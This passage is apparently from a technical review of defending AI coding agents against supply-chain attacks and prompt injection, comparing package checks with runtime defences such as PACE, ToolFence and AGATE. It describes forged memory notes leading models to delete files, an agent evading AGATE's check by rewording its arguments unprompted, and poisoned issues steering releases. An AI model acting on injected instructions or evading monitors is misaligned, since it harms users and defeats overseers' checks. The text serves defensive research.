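The other objection is that an analyst can apply the rule only to items on the list, and the most dangerous one may be missing. Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*. They applied three diagram-based methods designed for AI systems to a small company's software, which used language models to process customers' emails and write market reports. The diagram contained 10 processes, 7 data stores and 27 data flows.

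They compared the results with ten risks that the security organisation OWASP lists for language-model applications, nine of which were relevant. Together, the three methods identified threats in four categories: prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information, poisoned data or models, and excessive use of resources. None identified supply chain vulnerabilities or excessive agency, which means giving a model more freedom to act than is safe. The methods' diagrams had no specific symbols for items such as third-party libraries and container images.

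The study covers one system, and the researchers decided which threats matched which category. Seven members of the company's development team rated the methods after reading a report, without trying them. They preferred the only method that came with software, and asked for templates, short training sessions and integration with their usual task tracker. The gap in covering supply chain risks is hard to dismiss because all three methods shared it, but the study does not show that all diagrams have it.

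Analysts using the six-step method list components, stored files and later jobs by name, which should reduce this gap, but they can still miss the same kind of item. The maintainers of the invented library had listed the cache but were wrong about who could write to it, and none of the steps would have corrected them if they had not checked the platform's rules. No controlled study has tested whether analysts who use these six steps find more flaws than others.

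Analysts can rely less on memory by building the list from records, such as workflow files, account permissions, dependency lists and network connection logs. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues suggest extending tools that draw diagrams from source code so that the diagrams include supply chain components. This takes effort to set up, and someone has to repeat the analysis whenever a workflow or permission changes. Automated tools also miss some cases, as TaintAWI did.

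A project can also block whatever is not on the list. If the agent's machine can contact only approved addresses and write only to approved places, any forgotten channel is blocked. The triage agent would have been unable to change the cache even if nobody had thought about the cache. However, blocking will sometimes interrupt the agent's work, because it will need a legitimate service that nobody has approved. Each approval also has to be narrow, unlike Claude Code's approval of all of Hugging Face.

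## Checking components before an agent loads them

Under the integrity rule, a component gets a high level only if someone trusted has examined that exact version. The usual checks give less assurance. Each establishes one limited fact, such as who published the component or which system built it, and none shows that the component is harmless. In 2025 and 2026, attackers distributed malicious packages that passed several of these checks.

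### Pinning and postmark-mcp

Pinning a component by hash shows that a file is identical to the one someone chose earlier, but only if the client compares the hashes. The agents affected by Plugin4Shell skipped that comparison. This check protects against a publisher who releases a harmless component and alters it after people have installed it.

The npm package postmark-mcp contained an MCP server that let agents send email through a service called Postmark. Koi, the security company that discovered the attack, found that the first fifteen versions worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16, published in September 2025, added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to the developer. An agent using the tool had little chance of noticing, because the tool still sent each message and reported success.

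The Hacker News (2025) reports that the developer uploaded the package on 15 September and released the harmful version two days later, though Koi warns that such a tool can be legitimate for months before it turns harmful. The Hacker News puts total downloads at 1,643. Koi guesses that about 300 organisations were affected, assuming that a fifth of the weekly downloads led to active use.

A pin to version 1.0.15 would have kept out the line added in 1.0.16. Anyone who had pinned 1.0.16 would have kept that line even after the developer deleted the package from npm, because deletion does not affect installed copies.

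### Signing and mistaken identity

A hash alone does not identify a package's publisher. Kalu and Davis argue that this matters most when a package passes through a mirror, a company cache or a removable disk, because the registry's controls no longer apply to the file. Someone who controls a mirror could replace both a package and its published hash, but could not produce the publisher's signature without the private key.

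A signature shows only that someone with the key signed the file. SolarWinds itself signed the update that attackers had altered. The user also has to know whose signature to expect. The developer of postmark-mcp had copied the code and name of a real project on GitHub, but Postmark had never published its MCP server on npm. If the developer had signed the package under his own name, the signature would have been valid, and only users who knew that he did not work for Postmark would have had reason to suspect the package.

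Trusted publishing lets a maintainer publish to npm without a long-lived token. The maintainer names a GitHub repository and workflow, and npm gives that workflow a credential that expires within minutes. This is safe only if npm identifies the repository correctly.

Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) describes a flaw in how npm identified repositories. npm recorded each repository by its name, but a name can pass to a new owner. GitHub also gives every repository a permanent number and includes it in the identity token that a workflow presents, but npm did not check the number.

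When a maintainer renamed, transferred or deleted a repository, its old name could become available. An attacker could register that name, add a workflow file with the expected filename, and publish new versions of the package without stealing anything. Researchers at Bloom Security carried out the whole attack on their own package. They counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, with a combined total of over a million downloads a month. Nobody knows whether attackers used the flaw.

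A release published this way would have carried a valid attestation containing the name of the attacker's repository. Help Net Security advises users to check that the attestation contains the right name. That check would only help a user who knew that the project had moved, because the attacker's repository has the same name as the one that the project's earlier, genuine releases came from.

Bloom reported the flaw in June 2026, and GitHub announced a fix on 2 October. A new configuration now expires after 48 hours if nobody has published with it, and the first successful release ties it to the repository's permanent identity. GitHub's statement does not cover configurations that maintainers had used before the change. GitHub (2026) had responded to a similar weakness in April, when it announced that it would add permanent numbers to the identity that workflows present to cloud services.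 Without those numbers, the new owner of a recycled name could pose as the old one.

### Valid attestations on malicious packages

Several reports correctly say that recent npm worms spread in packages with valid provenance attestations. The attestations were valid for different reasons, and the remedies also differ.

The best-documented case is the attack of 11 May 2026 on TanStack, a collection of JavaScript libraries, in which attackers published 84 malicious releases of 42 packages. According to SLSA (2026), the project behind the specification, a TanStack workflow ran code from a stranger's pull request with the main project's privileges. That code altered the shared build cache, as in the attack that exposed Cline's tokens. When the release workflow loaded the altered files, the attackers' code copied the workflow's identity token from the machine's memory and used it to sign and publish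 packages.

The attestations correctly listed TanStack's repository, release workflow and main branch. Examining them could not have distinguished the malicious packages from genuine ones.

In the TanStack attack, the malicious code came from the cache, not from the project's source, and the attacker bypassed the workflow's normal publishing step. The common description of such packages as genuine builds of malicious code therefore does not quite fit. Both workflow runs failed. According to SLSA, an alert for packages published during failed runs would have revealed the attack within minutes, but standard verification tools don't check whether a run succeeded.

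SLSA disputes some reports that the packages met its Build Level 3. npm's attestations reach Level 2, which requires a hosted build platform and an authenticated attestation. Level 3 also requires isolation, so that one build cannot alter another's cache and no build step can reach the signing credentials. SLSA has an interest in defending its specification, but the isolation requirements rule out the route the attackers took. In June 2026, GitHub stopped less trusted workflows from changing the shared cache. It also changed its standard download step to refuse outsiders' code by default in the workflows that attackers most often exploit.

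In the Red Hat attack that began the Miasma campaign, the attacker published packages from temporary branches, and npm accepted them because it checked the workflow's filename but not its branch (Proulx, 2026, *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch*). The attestations did record the temporary branches accurately, so a user who accepted only releases from the main branch would have rejected the packages.

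That rule would not have helped with keyv, a caching library with about 127 million downloads a week. SC Media's *Inside the fourth wave of the Shai-Hulud npm worm* reports that in August 2026 an attacker took over the GitHub account behind keyv, added malicious code to the main branch, and made an ordinary release. The release was a genuine build of malicious code, and every field in the attestation was correct.

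SLSA suggests two further checks. The first is for an independent party to rebuild the package from the same source and compare the results. This would have exposed the TanStack packages, but rebuilding keyv would have reproduced the malicious code. The second is for users to require a signed record of how each change entered the source, including whether anyone reviewed it. This might have blocked the keyv release, unless the attacker could also have satisfied or disabled the review requirement.

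### Scanning, review and waiting

Scans and reviews can be valuable, but a clean result shows only that nobody recognised a problem. Koi's scanner flagged postmark-mcp because version 1.0.16 behaved differently from earlier versions. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) announced that maintainers can approve a staged release only after npm has finished scanning it for malware. Scanning is weakest when the harmful part arrives after the scan, as in Mozilla's 0DIN demonstration, where the final commands were in a DNS record.

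A company can also set up an internal mirror, its own copy of a registry, and hold back each new version for a few days so that other people have time to discover an attack. They can discover it before anyone falls victim, because security companies install new packages to examine them, as they did with the package that Mythos 5 published.

Waiting before installing a new release works well against attacks that end quickly. Cline's altered release lasted about eight hours. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* describes malware in dforge-mcp, another npm package containing an MCP server, in September 2026. The malicious release had a valid attestation but was the latest version for less than 36 minutes.

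Since July 2026, GitHub's Dependabot, which proposes dependency updates, has waited three days by default before proposing a new version. It exempts security fixes, since delaying those would leave known flaws open. Three days would have been too short to catch the harmful release of postmark-mcp, because Koi published its report eight days after that release, on 25 September 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*. The public malware record, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), appeared a day after the report.

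Dependabot's delay also applies only to the updates it proposes, so it does not cover packages that an agent installs by running a command itself. Bloom estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical work computer and nearly 350 on a developer's, not counting dependencies. Bloom sells security products, and its figures come from dozens of organisations that may not be typical, but even a much lower number would be too many for a person to examine one by one. An internal mirror can apply the delay to all these installations if the agent's machine cannot reach the public registry. The mirror adds another place where a package could be altered, so the installing machine should still check signatures.

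| Check | What it shows | What it leaves open | Attack that shows the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinning by hash | The file is the one someone chose, if the client compares hashes | Whether that file was safe | Plugin4Shell |
| Signing | Someone with the private key signed this file | Whether the signer is honest and is the party the user expects | SolarWinds |
| Provenance attestation | Which repository, workflow and platform produced the file | Whether the source was honest and the build was free of interference | keyv, TanStack |
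| Scanning and review | Nobody recognised a problem | New methods, dormant triggers and content that arrives later | 0DIN's repository |
| Mirror with a waiting period | The version has been public for a set time without a known alarm | Attacks that take longer to discover | postmark-mcp |

### Skills and hosted servers

Skills are harder to check than packages because much of a skill is prose, which isn't executed according to strict rules as code is. The effect of a written instruction depends on the model that reads it, the user's request, and whatever else is in the context. Pinning a skill fixes its text, but its effect can still change when the vendor updates the model. Testing a skill with one model and a few requests therefore shows only some of its possible effects.

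A user of a remote MCP server has no file to pin or scan, and the operator can make the server behave well whenever a reviewer seems to be testing it. An attestation for the server's published source code would not prove that the operator is running that code.

Signed tool definitions would close part of this gap. If the publisher signed each tool's name, description and accepted inputs, the harness could store the version the user approved and ask for approval again whenever it changed. An operator could then no longer add instructions to a tool's description without the user's approval, and nobody between the server and the user could alter it undetected.

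A signature on a tool's definition would not cover what the tool does when the agent calls it. For example, postmark-mcp could have copied every email without changing its definition. In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) tested eight malicious tools that all kept the descriptions of the harmless originals, so signed definitions would not have shown that they were malicious.

An inventory of agent components would help mainly after an attack. It would list the skills, plugins and MCP servers on each machine, along with their versions, their publishers and the credentials they can reach. Koi says that MCP servers are missing from companies' records of the software they use. With an inventory, a company could have found every copy of postmark-mcp 1.0.16 within minutes of the first warning.

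The inventory should also record when each component runs. The malware in dforge-mcp started when someone launched the server, not when they installed it. A company that knew only which machines had installed the package could not tell which ones the attacker had reached.

### PACE and the limits of approval

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *PACE* that approving a component before use sometimes cannot justify trusting it later, however carefully the reviewer weighs the evidence. Their example is a skill for sending email, whose code takes a text and sends it. One variant instructs the model to fill in a fixed template, while another instructs it to copy a password or key from its context into the message. Both variants have the same code and accept the same inputs, so a check that examines only those cannot distinguish them.

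The argument needs an exact definition of a leak. Imagine running the agent twice in the same context, except that the secret is s₀ in one run and s₁ in the other. Let P₀ and P₁ be the probability distributions of the emails it sends. The skill counts as safe if, for every context and every pair of secrets,

d(P₀, P₁) ≤ δ,

where δ is a small tolerance and d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P₀ and P₁ give to the same event. If the skill always sends the same template, the emails do not depend on the secret and d = 0. If it always copies the secret into the message, the two runs never produce the same email and d = 1.

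Now suppose that a gate decides, from its evidence E about a skill, whether the skill may send email without any further check. If

E(safe skill) = E(leaking skill),

the gate must treat the two alike. A sound gate never exempts the leaking skill, so it cannot exempt the safe one either. Both need a check each time they try to send something.

Li and colleagues state that their theorem does not apply when the evidence distinguishes the two variants. For example, a person who read the instructions would probably notice a request to put a password in an email. With automated review, attackers can probably find written instructions that change what the agent does without changing the reviewer's verdict, because they can keep rewording the text and testing it. If the reviewer is a language model, the attacker's text may also influence its judgement.

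The gate in the theorem can only exempt a skill from later checks or keep checking it. Real gates can also reject a skill outright, and the theorem gives no reason to stop doing that. It does undermine approving a component once and then letting it run without further checks. Li and colleagues' system therefore checks each tool call just before it runs, and in their tests it usually let fewer attacks succeed than competing defences.

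### Cheap and common attacks

Checks before use can still stop many real attacks. Antivirus programs recognised most of the malicious skills that Guo and colleagues collected from ClawHub, and blocking two accounts would have removed most of the collection. Attackers can adapt, but they have to write new malware and build up new identities, so each attack takes more work.

ToolGuardian provides modest support from a controlled test. Ravindran and Deochake tested their system on eight harmless tools and eight malicious variants built from real open-source MCP tools. The system collected each tool's description, recorded its requests to the operating system, and observed its effects in a mock environment. It then applied written rules to this information. A rule might reject a tool that both runs shell commands and uses the network.

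The system classified 88% of the tools correctly, with an F1 score of 0.86 for rejections. F1 combines the share of malicious tools that the system rejected with the share of rejected tools that were malicious. If the system either accepted or rejected each tool, the only result that fits both figures is that it rejected six of the eight malicious tools and none of the harmless ones.

This result is encouraging for attacks that change only the code, but the test was very small. Detecting six out of eight is compatible with a true detection rate from about 41% to 93%. Rejecting none of eight harmless tools is compatible with wrongly rejecting up to about 32% of them, which would be a serious problem in a catalogue where almost all the tools are harmless. The researchers also made the malicious variants themselves, so the result may not carry over to attackers who know the rules.

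When ToolGuardian also analysed the tools' source code, it found more risky behaviour but rejected more harmless tools that had broad capabilities. A useful tool for running commands or managing files needs many of the same powers as a malicious one, and whether it should use them depends on the task. Ravindran and Deochake give the example of network access, which is appropriate for a weather query but may be dangerous just after the agent has read sensitive files. A check made before the tool has a task cannot distinguish these two situations.

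## Checking each action while the agent runs

The harness handles every tool call an agent makes, so it can hold a call back until separate software has checked it. The check can use the task, the exact call, and the material the agent has read, which nobody had when they approved the agent's components. Li and colleagues, who argued that approving a skill in advance cannot always justify trusting it later, built PACE to work at this point.

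The check starts from the user's authenticated request, which is one the harness received through the user's own channel. Text in an issue or a memory file that claims to come from the user does not count. The check then traces the source of each argument (a value passed to the tool, such as a package name or an address). It also looks up the call's effect, such as whether it only reads a file or publishes something that thousands of people may install.

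Experiments give little reason to rely on a model to make these comparisons itself. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, tested whether forged notes in an agent's memory would lead models to delete files. GPT-5.5 never did so when the note used alarming headings that claimed system authority, but it did in 84% of trials when the note calmly described routine maintenance. A good test result also may not last. Under one combination of instructions and attack, GPT-4.1 tried to delete the files in 16 of 74 trials on one version of the vendor's servers and in 1 of 126 on another.

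### One call, from request to release

Suppose a maintainer tells an agent to publish version 2.4.1 of a library from the project's main branch. The agent reads recent issues to write the release notes, and an attacker wrote one of those issues. The check in this example is invented, but it follows the design in *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026), with some additions from PACE.

Before the agent reads any issues, the software turns the maintainer's request into a permission. The permission covers one tool, the one that publishes packages, and allows one use. It also fixes where the value of each argument must come from:

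| Argument | Required source |
|---|---|
| Package name | The maintainer's request |
| Version number | The maintainer's request |
| File to publish | The hash that the build job reported for the main branch |
| Registry address | The project's settings, fixed before the session |
| Release notes | Free for the agent to write |

When the agent proposes a call c, ordinary software decides whether to run it:

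allow(c) = S(c) ∧ T(c) ∧ B(c) ∧ (k > 0),

where ∧ means "and". S(c) is true if the task has reached the right stage, which here means that the build has finished. T(c) is true if the permission covers this tool and this effect. B(c) is true if every sensitive argument has the required value or source, and k is the number of uses left. If any part is false, the harness refuses the call.

Suppose the attacker's issue leads the agent to publish a different file. The tool, package name and version all match the maintainer's request, so a list of allowed tools would permit the call. But B(c) is false, because the file's hash differs from the one the build job reported. If the agent publishes the right file, k falls to zero, and another release needs a new request.

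The file must also stay the same between the check and the release. PACE therefore stores a copy of each argument or fixes its version, and it refuses any call for which it can do neither.

The release notes are harder to control. They are public, so an agent that had read a secret could reveal it there. PACE searches outgoing text for known secrets, including some encoded forms, but it would miss a secret the agent had split up or paraphrased. Keeping secrets out of the session is safer.

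A call can pass this check and still do harm. If the main branch contains malicious code, the check will allow the agent to publish it. A check that starts from the user's request also cannot detect that someone has deceived the user. In a test by Li, Cao and Xiao, five of 285 unauthorised actions passed their full set of checks. All five came from one task, in which the user's own request gave an attacker's bank account as that of a new landlord.

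### CaMeL and its successors

Researchers often compare later systems with CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). As Li, Cao and Xiao describe it, one model plans the work from the trusted request, and a separate, quarantined model processes untrusted data. A custom interpreter runs the plan and records where each value came from and who may receive it. Text in an issue can therefore supply a value but cannot add a step to the plan.

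This works poorly when the next step depends on what the agent finds. Li and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDyn, a benchmark of tasks that require an agent to change its plan as it goes. With two of their three models, no attack succeeded, but the agent also completed none of the legitimate tasks, so the zero attack success rate is little evidence that CaMeL is a useful defence there.

ToolFence keeps the agent's usual way of working. A model that sees only the user's request and a trusted list of tools writes the initial permissions, and ordinary software applies them. If a legitimate step lacks a permission it needs, a separate model can review the proposed step and add the permission. In a test with Llama 3.3 70B, removing this option reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 44.3% to 35.8%, below the undefended agent's 40.1%. Removing the checks on argument values instead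 raised attack success from 5.1% to 24.0%.

PACE checks whether untrusted material or a secret could have influenced a dangerous call, and then whether the user's request authorises the call's effects. The proofs of its guarantees cover a strict version, but the published results come from a more permissive one, which can allow a call that the first check blocked if the user's request authorises it. The full guarantees therefore do not apply to the tested version.

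*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) makes decisions without a model. Authority comes from settings the operator writes and approvals the harness records. Each approval applies to one exact set of arguments, so changing a recipient requires a new approval. To trace data, AGATE stores fingerprints of short passages the agent has read and looks for them in what the agent sends or writes.

The results below come mostly from AgentDojo, whose tasks do not involve software development.

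| System and tester | Model and benchmark | Attack success, without and with the defence | Legitimate tasks completed, without and with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, tested by ToolFence's developers | Qwen3-max, AgentDojo | 21.2%, 0.0% | 66.3%, 43.1% |
| CaMeL, tested by PACE's developers | GPT-5.6 Luna, AgentDojo | 100%, 36.1% | 73.8%, 57.0% |
| ToolFence, own test | Qwen3-max, AgentDojo | 21.2%, 0.0% | 66.3%, 64.3% |
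| ToolFence, own test | Qwen3-max, AgentLAB | 76.3%, 29.4% | 62.4%, 61.1% |
| PACE, own test | GPT-5.6 Luna, AgentDojo | 100%, 8.1% | 73.8%, 72.1% |
| AGATE, own test | Several, no standard benchmark | No comparable rate | Denials in 6 of 11 harmless scenarios |

The two results for CaMeL show how much the test conditions matter. The gap between them must come from differences in the models, the attacks or the way each team set CaMeL up. The PACE paper reports the most successful group of attacks, while the ToolFence paper averages six types, but this does not explain the gap. If one of those six types had worked a third of the time, the average would have been above 0.0%. Both teams were also comparing CaMeL with their own product.

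CaMeL was slow in the one test that measured speed. On 200 AgentDojo cases with Qwen3-max, it took 81.7 seconds on average, compared with 10.3 for ToolFence and 6.3 for the undefended agent.

ToolFence did worst on AgentLAB, where an attacker spreads malicious material over several records that the agent encounters during a long task. A harmful action can then look like a necessary step, and the reviewing model may grant an overly broad permission. A patient attacker could try something similar on a software project by opening several issues that each look reasonable.

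PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons across eight benchmarks and tied for the lowest in another 14. But 30.8% of the strengthened attacks in InjecAgent-Enhanced still succeeded with GPT-5.6 Luna.

Much simpler checks can also help. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) reports results for a filter in which a model chooses the tools a task needs before the agent starts. On 76 tasks, attacks succeeded 6.5% of the time, and the agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as it did without the filter. When Li, Cao and Xiao tested such a filter with Qwen3-max, however, completed tasks fell from 66.3% to 48.3%. A tool filter also cannot stop an agent from using a permitted tool to publish the wrong file.

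### Attackers who adapt to the defence

PACE is the only one of these four systems with published results against attacks adjusted in response to the defence. Li and colleagues searched automatically for attacks on 30 AgentDojo targets, with up to 50 attempts per target. The search succeeded on 21 targets when the agent had no defence and on none when it used PACE. PACE blocked 157 calls to the targeted tools, which shows that the model still often followed the attacker's instructions.

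This evidence is encouraging but limited. With no successes in 30 cases, the true success rate could still be as high as about 11%. The experiment used only one model. Every target was an action that the user's request did not authorise, so the experiment did not test what happens when an attacker wants an action that the request allows.

ToolFence's main tests used attacks that researchers had fixed in advance, including the AgentLAB attacks, which an automated attacker had refined without ToolFence in place. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues leave adaptive attacks on AGATE to future work, but one of their runs shows why testing against them matters. A forged approval in a memory file led an agent to try to empty a simulated mailbox. AGATE blocked a call because the call's text matched material from an untrusted source. The agent then reworded the arguments, though nobody had told it to evade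 the check, and the deletion request went through.

In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 71 works on recording and checking what agents do. They found that the papers without peer review were concentrated in a few areas, including enforcement at run time, and they advise readers to discount conclusions in those areas more heavily.

### The price of strict rules

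In a study that Leong published in August 2026 and corrected in October, a fully enforced defence stopped every attack but also blocked every harmless request for a privileged action that came from a user or a tool. Without a defence, 18.5% of attacks succeeded. The study included 4,500 trials with GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Each request had a label showing its source, and the software's rule was to block privileged requests from certain sources before the model saw them. Leong points out that the result therefore measures filtering by label. It does not show whether the software could recognise forged messages, which a separate experiment tested.

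The value of such a rule depends on how common attacks are and how much damage they do. Suppose one in 1,000 privileged requests is an attack, and 18.5% of attacks would succeed without the rule. For every 1,000 requests, the rule blocks 999 legitimate ones and prevents 0.185 successful attacks on average. Few people would accept this for editing files, but it might be reasonable for publishing a package with millions of users, provided that maintainers have another way to make a release.

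PACE measured more precisely how much strict checks reduce an agent's ability to complete legitimate tasks. It tested eight versions of its system, with different parts switched on or off, on 1,167 cases using the model Qwen 3.8 27B. With only the influence check, which resembles the integrity rule, no AgentDojo attacks succeeded, compared with 37.4% without a defence. But the share of legitimate tasks completed fell from 76.8% to 13.6% on AgentDojo, and from 66.7% to zero on AgentDyn.

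Checking only whether the user's request authorised each effect also stopped every AgentDojo attack in this test, and the agent completed 64.6% of its tasks. These results support the objection that, under the integrity rule, an agent soon reads too much untrusted material to do anything useful. They also suggest addressing this by judging each call on what the user authorised and where its arguments came from, as well as on what the session has read.

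In the publishing example, the agent has read a stranger's issue, so the integrity rule lowers its session to level 0 and bars it from publishing. The ToolFence-style check allows the release because the stranger chose none of the call's sensitive arguments. The stranger may still influence the release notes or persuade the agent not to publish at all.

In this experiment, even the complete version of PACE finished only 33.3% of AgentDyn tasks, half as many as the undefended agent. Across the full benchmarks, its completion rate fell by no more than three percentage points, so the result depends strongly on the mix of tasks.

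Ordinary work can resemble an attack and trigger false alarms. AGATE denied a total of eight actions across 6 of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios. Five of the denials occurred because the agent had legitimately reused text from a file, and copying text is a large part of what coding agents do. Another two occurred because of confusion over file names.

More precise permissions reduce these drawbacks but leave a gap. In Leong's separate experiment, a program outside the model checked the origin of each message and the folder that each deletion would affect. It rejected all 750 messages that were forged, altered, reused or unsigned, and no file outside the permitted folder was deleted in 1,350 trials. These results show that the program worked as designed, but they do not measure how well it would withstand an attacker who studied it.

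But when a properly signed message contained an attacker's request to delete files inside the permitted folder, the files were deleted in 31 of 42 trials. The signature showed which system had passed the message on, and the permission covered the folder, but neither showed that the user wanted those files deleted. In a software project, an agent allowed to edit any file on a branch could similarly add a stranger's malicious change without exceeding its permission.

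### Containment

Containment limits the damage when both the model and the check fail. A sandbox can keep an agent away from the developer's other files and saved logins, but it has to control what the agent actually reaches. In Leong's experiment, the permitted folder contained a symbolic link (a file-system shortcut) that led outside it. A check that first followed the link blocked all 34 attempts to delete files through it, whereas a check that looked only at the written path would have allowed them.

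A disposable build machine removes malware that would otherwise survive into the next job, but not anything the job has already sent elsewhere, such as the altered files in TanStack's shared cache.

An outbound allow-list restricts the addresses a machine can contact. It works best when the list is short and each service on it accepts little from the agent. Claude Code's approval of all of Hugging Face was too broad, since an attacker could read a secret from download counts. A build machine that can reach only an internal package mirror gives an attacker fewer ways to extract secrets than one that can reach a public platform.

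Short-lived credentials limit how long an attacker can use a stolen token. If Cline's npm token had expired within minutes, the attacker could not have used it eight days after the maintainers thought they had revoked it. But a short lifetime does not help if the attacker can get another token.

With trusted publishing, for example, a workflow gets a temporary npm credential by presenting a signed statement of its identity from GitHub. Any code in the same job that can make this request can get the credential too. Publishing takes seconds, so one credential is enough, and if it expires, the code can request another while the job is running.

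An agent on a machine that can request publishing tokens can therefore publish, even if no tokens are stored there. An analyst who lists only stored tokens might wrongly conclude that it cannot. The list of what an agent holds should include permission to request identity statements, access to cloud services that issue keys, and any login session that can create new tokens. RyotaK's attack on Claude Code's GitHub action relied on a permission to request identity statements.

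The remedy is to run reading and publishing as separate jobs. In one job, an agent can read issues, install packages and prepare a change, but the job has no permission to request a publishing credential. After a person reviews and merges the change, a second job builds the package from the main branch and passes the file and its hash to a small publishing job. The publishing job only compares the hash and uploads the file, without running an agent or loading a shared cache. Malicious code in the package would still reach users, but it could not steal the credential during the build.

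Restricting an agent in one place may lead it to cause the same harm in another. After Zhang, Cheng and colleagues restricted the tools that run commands in one deployment of the agent OpenClaw, the number of attack sequences that took effect through reading tools rose from three to eight. The researchers did not compare the same attacks before and after, so the restriction may not have caused the increase. The increase is still a good reason to test every route to a secret after closing one.

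### What people do with repeated prompts

Human approval can serve as a final check, but people may stop paying attention when the requests are frequent. Li, Cao and Xiao cite a March 2026 report from Anthropic which found that users accept the vast majority of permission prompts. This fits Vyskočil and colleagues' expectation that most developers would eventually allow everything.

A high acceptance rate does not prove that users are careless. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests and one is harmful. A careful user would accept 199, or 99.5%, and a user who never read them would accept 100%. To tell these users apart, researchers would have to measure how often people reject harmful requests, and how that changes as the number of prompts grows. A high acceptance rate shows only that most prompts do not change what the agent does, which gives users little reason to keep reading them.

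The content of an approval prompt matters as well as its frequency. In the forged pull-request attack by Choi and colleagues, the agent's explanation would have misled even a person who read it carefully. The harness should therefore write the prompt from its own records. For a release, it could show the package name, the file's hash, the source commit and the changes since the last version, and label the agent's explanation as coming from the agent.

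An approval should apply only to what the person saw. AGATE ties each approval to the exact arguments, and by default the approval expires after 30 minutes or three uses. For publishing, a limit of one use would be safer. Staged publishing on npm gives similar protection outside the harness.

Some developers hand part of this work to another model. In one ToolFence experiment, a model that judged every call reduced attack success from 45.4% to 7.0%, but tasks took 3.6 times as long as without a defence. The full system reduced attack success to 5.1%, and tasks took 1.8 times as long, because fixed rules settled most calls and the model reviewed only the exceptions. Rules could also reduce how many requests people review. If rules handle routine reads and tests, a developer might see one request a day, for a release, and have time to examine it.

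### Official guidance

In May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published guidance titled *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). According to CISA (2026), a US agency that helped write it, the guidance recommends that organisations deny agents broad or unrestricted access, particularly to sensitive data and critical systems. It also recommends threat modelling, strong identity management, continuous monitoring and several layers of defence.

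The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) tells organisations to introduce agents gradually and limit them to low-risk tasks. Taken literally, this advice would rule out many current uses of coding agents, including any where the agent can publish software. In July, the agency added advice on logging agents' actions and being able to halt them.

ExecutiveGov's *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* lists managing third-party components among the guidance's main topics, so the agencies treat the supply chain as part of the problem. Their recommendations are expert judgement rather than experimental results. They carry weight because these agencies investigate real intrusions, but they do not show how much each measure reduces the risk.

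NIST has also started from existing controls. In August 2025 it proposed "control overlays", which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on how organisations should identify agents and authorise their actions. Both documents were early proposals for public comment.

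### Whether existing frameworks are enough

One view is that agents need no new security framework. The six agencies advise organisations to fit agents into existing frameworks, and zero trust already requires a decision on each request. Past attacks largely support this view. Narrow tokens, isolated caches, complete revocation and separate publishing jobs would have blocked or limited much of the damage at Cline, Nx and TanStack. Organisations without these controls would probably gain more from adding them than from a new system for monitoring agents.

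The opposing view is that an agent under prompt injection is a confused deputy, so checking its login and permissions before every call would not help. Each of Leong's 31 deletions passed such a check, with a valid signature and a valid permission. Attack success against ToolFence rose almost fivefold when the developers removed its checks on argument values but kept the permissions for tools and effects, which gives a rough measure of what login and permission checks miss.

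The disagreement is partly about what counts as new. NIST's account of zero trust allows an access decision to use many kinds of evidence, so a rule about where an action's argument came from fits its principles. But a typical access-control system receives the maintainer's agent's request to publish a file without any record of whether the maintainer, the build job or a stranger's issue supplied the file's address. The harness has to record this as the agent works and pass it to whatever makes the access decision.

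Existing frameworks therefore give good guidance on what an agent should be able to reach, and a project can apply it now with tools it already has. The software that tracks arguments is much less mature. Its own developers reported its best results, on tasks such as paying bills and sending messages, and nobody has yet shown how well it works on a busy software project.
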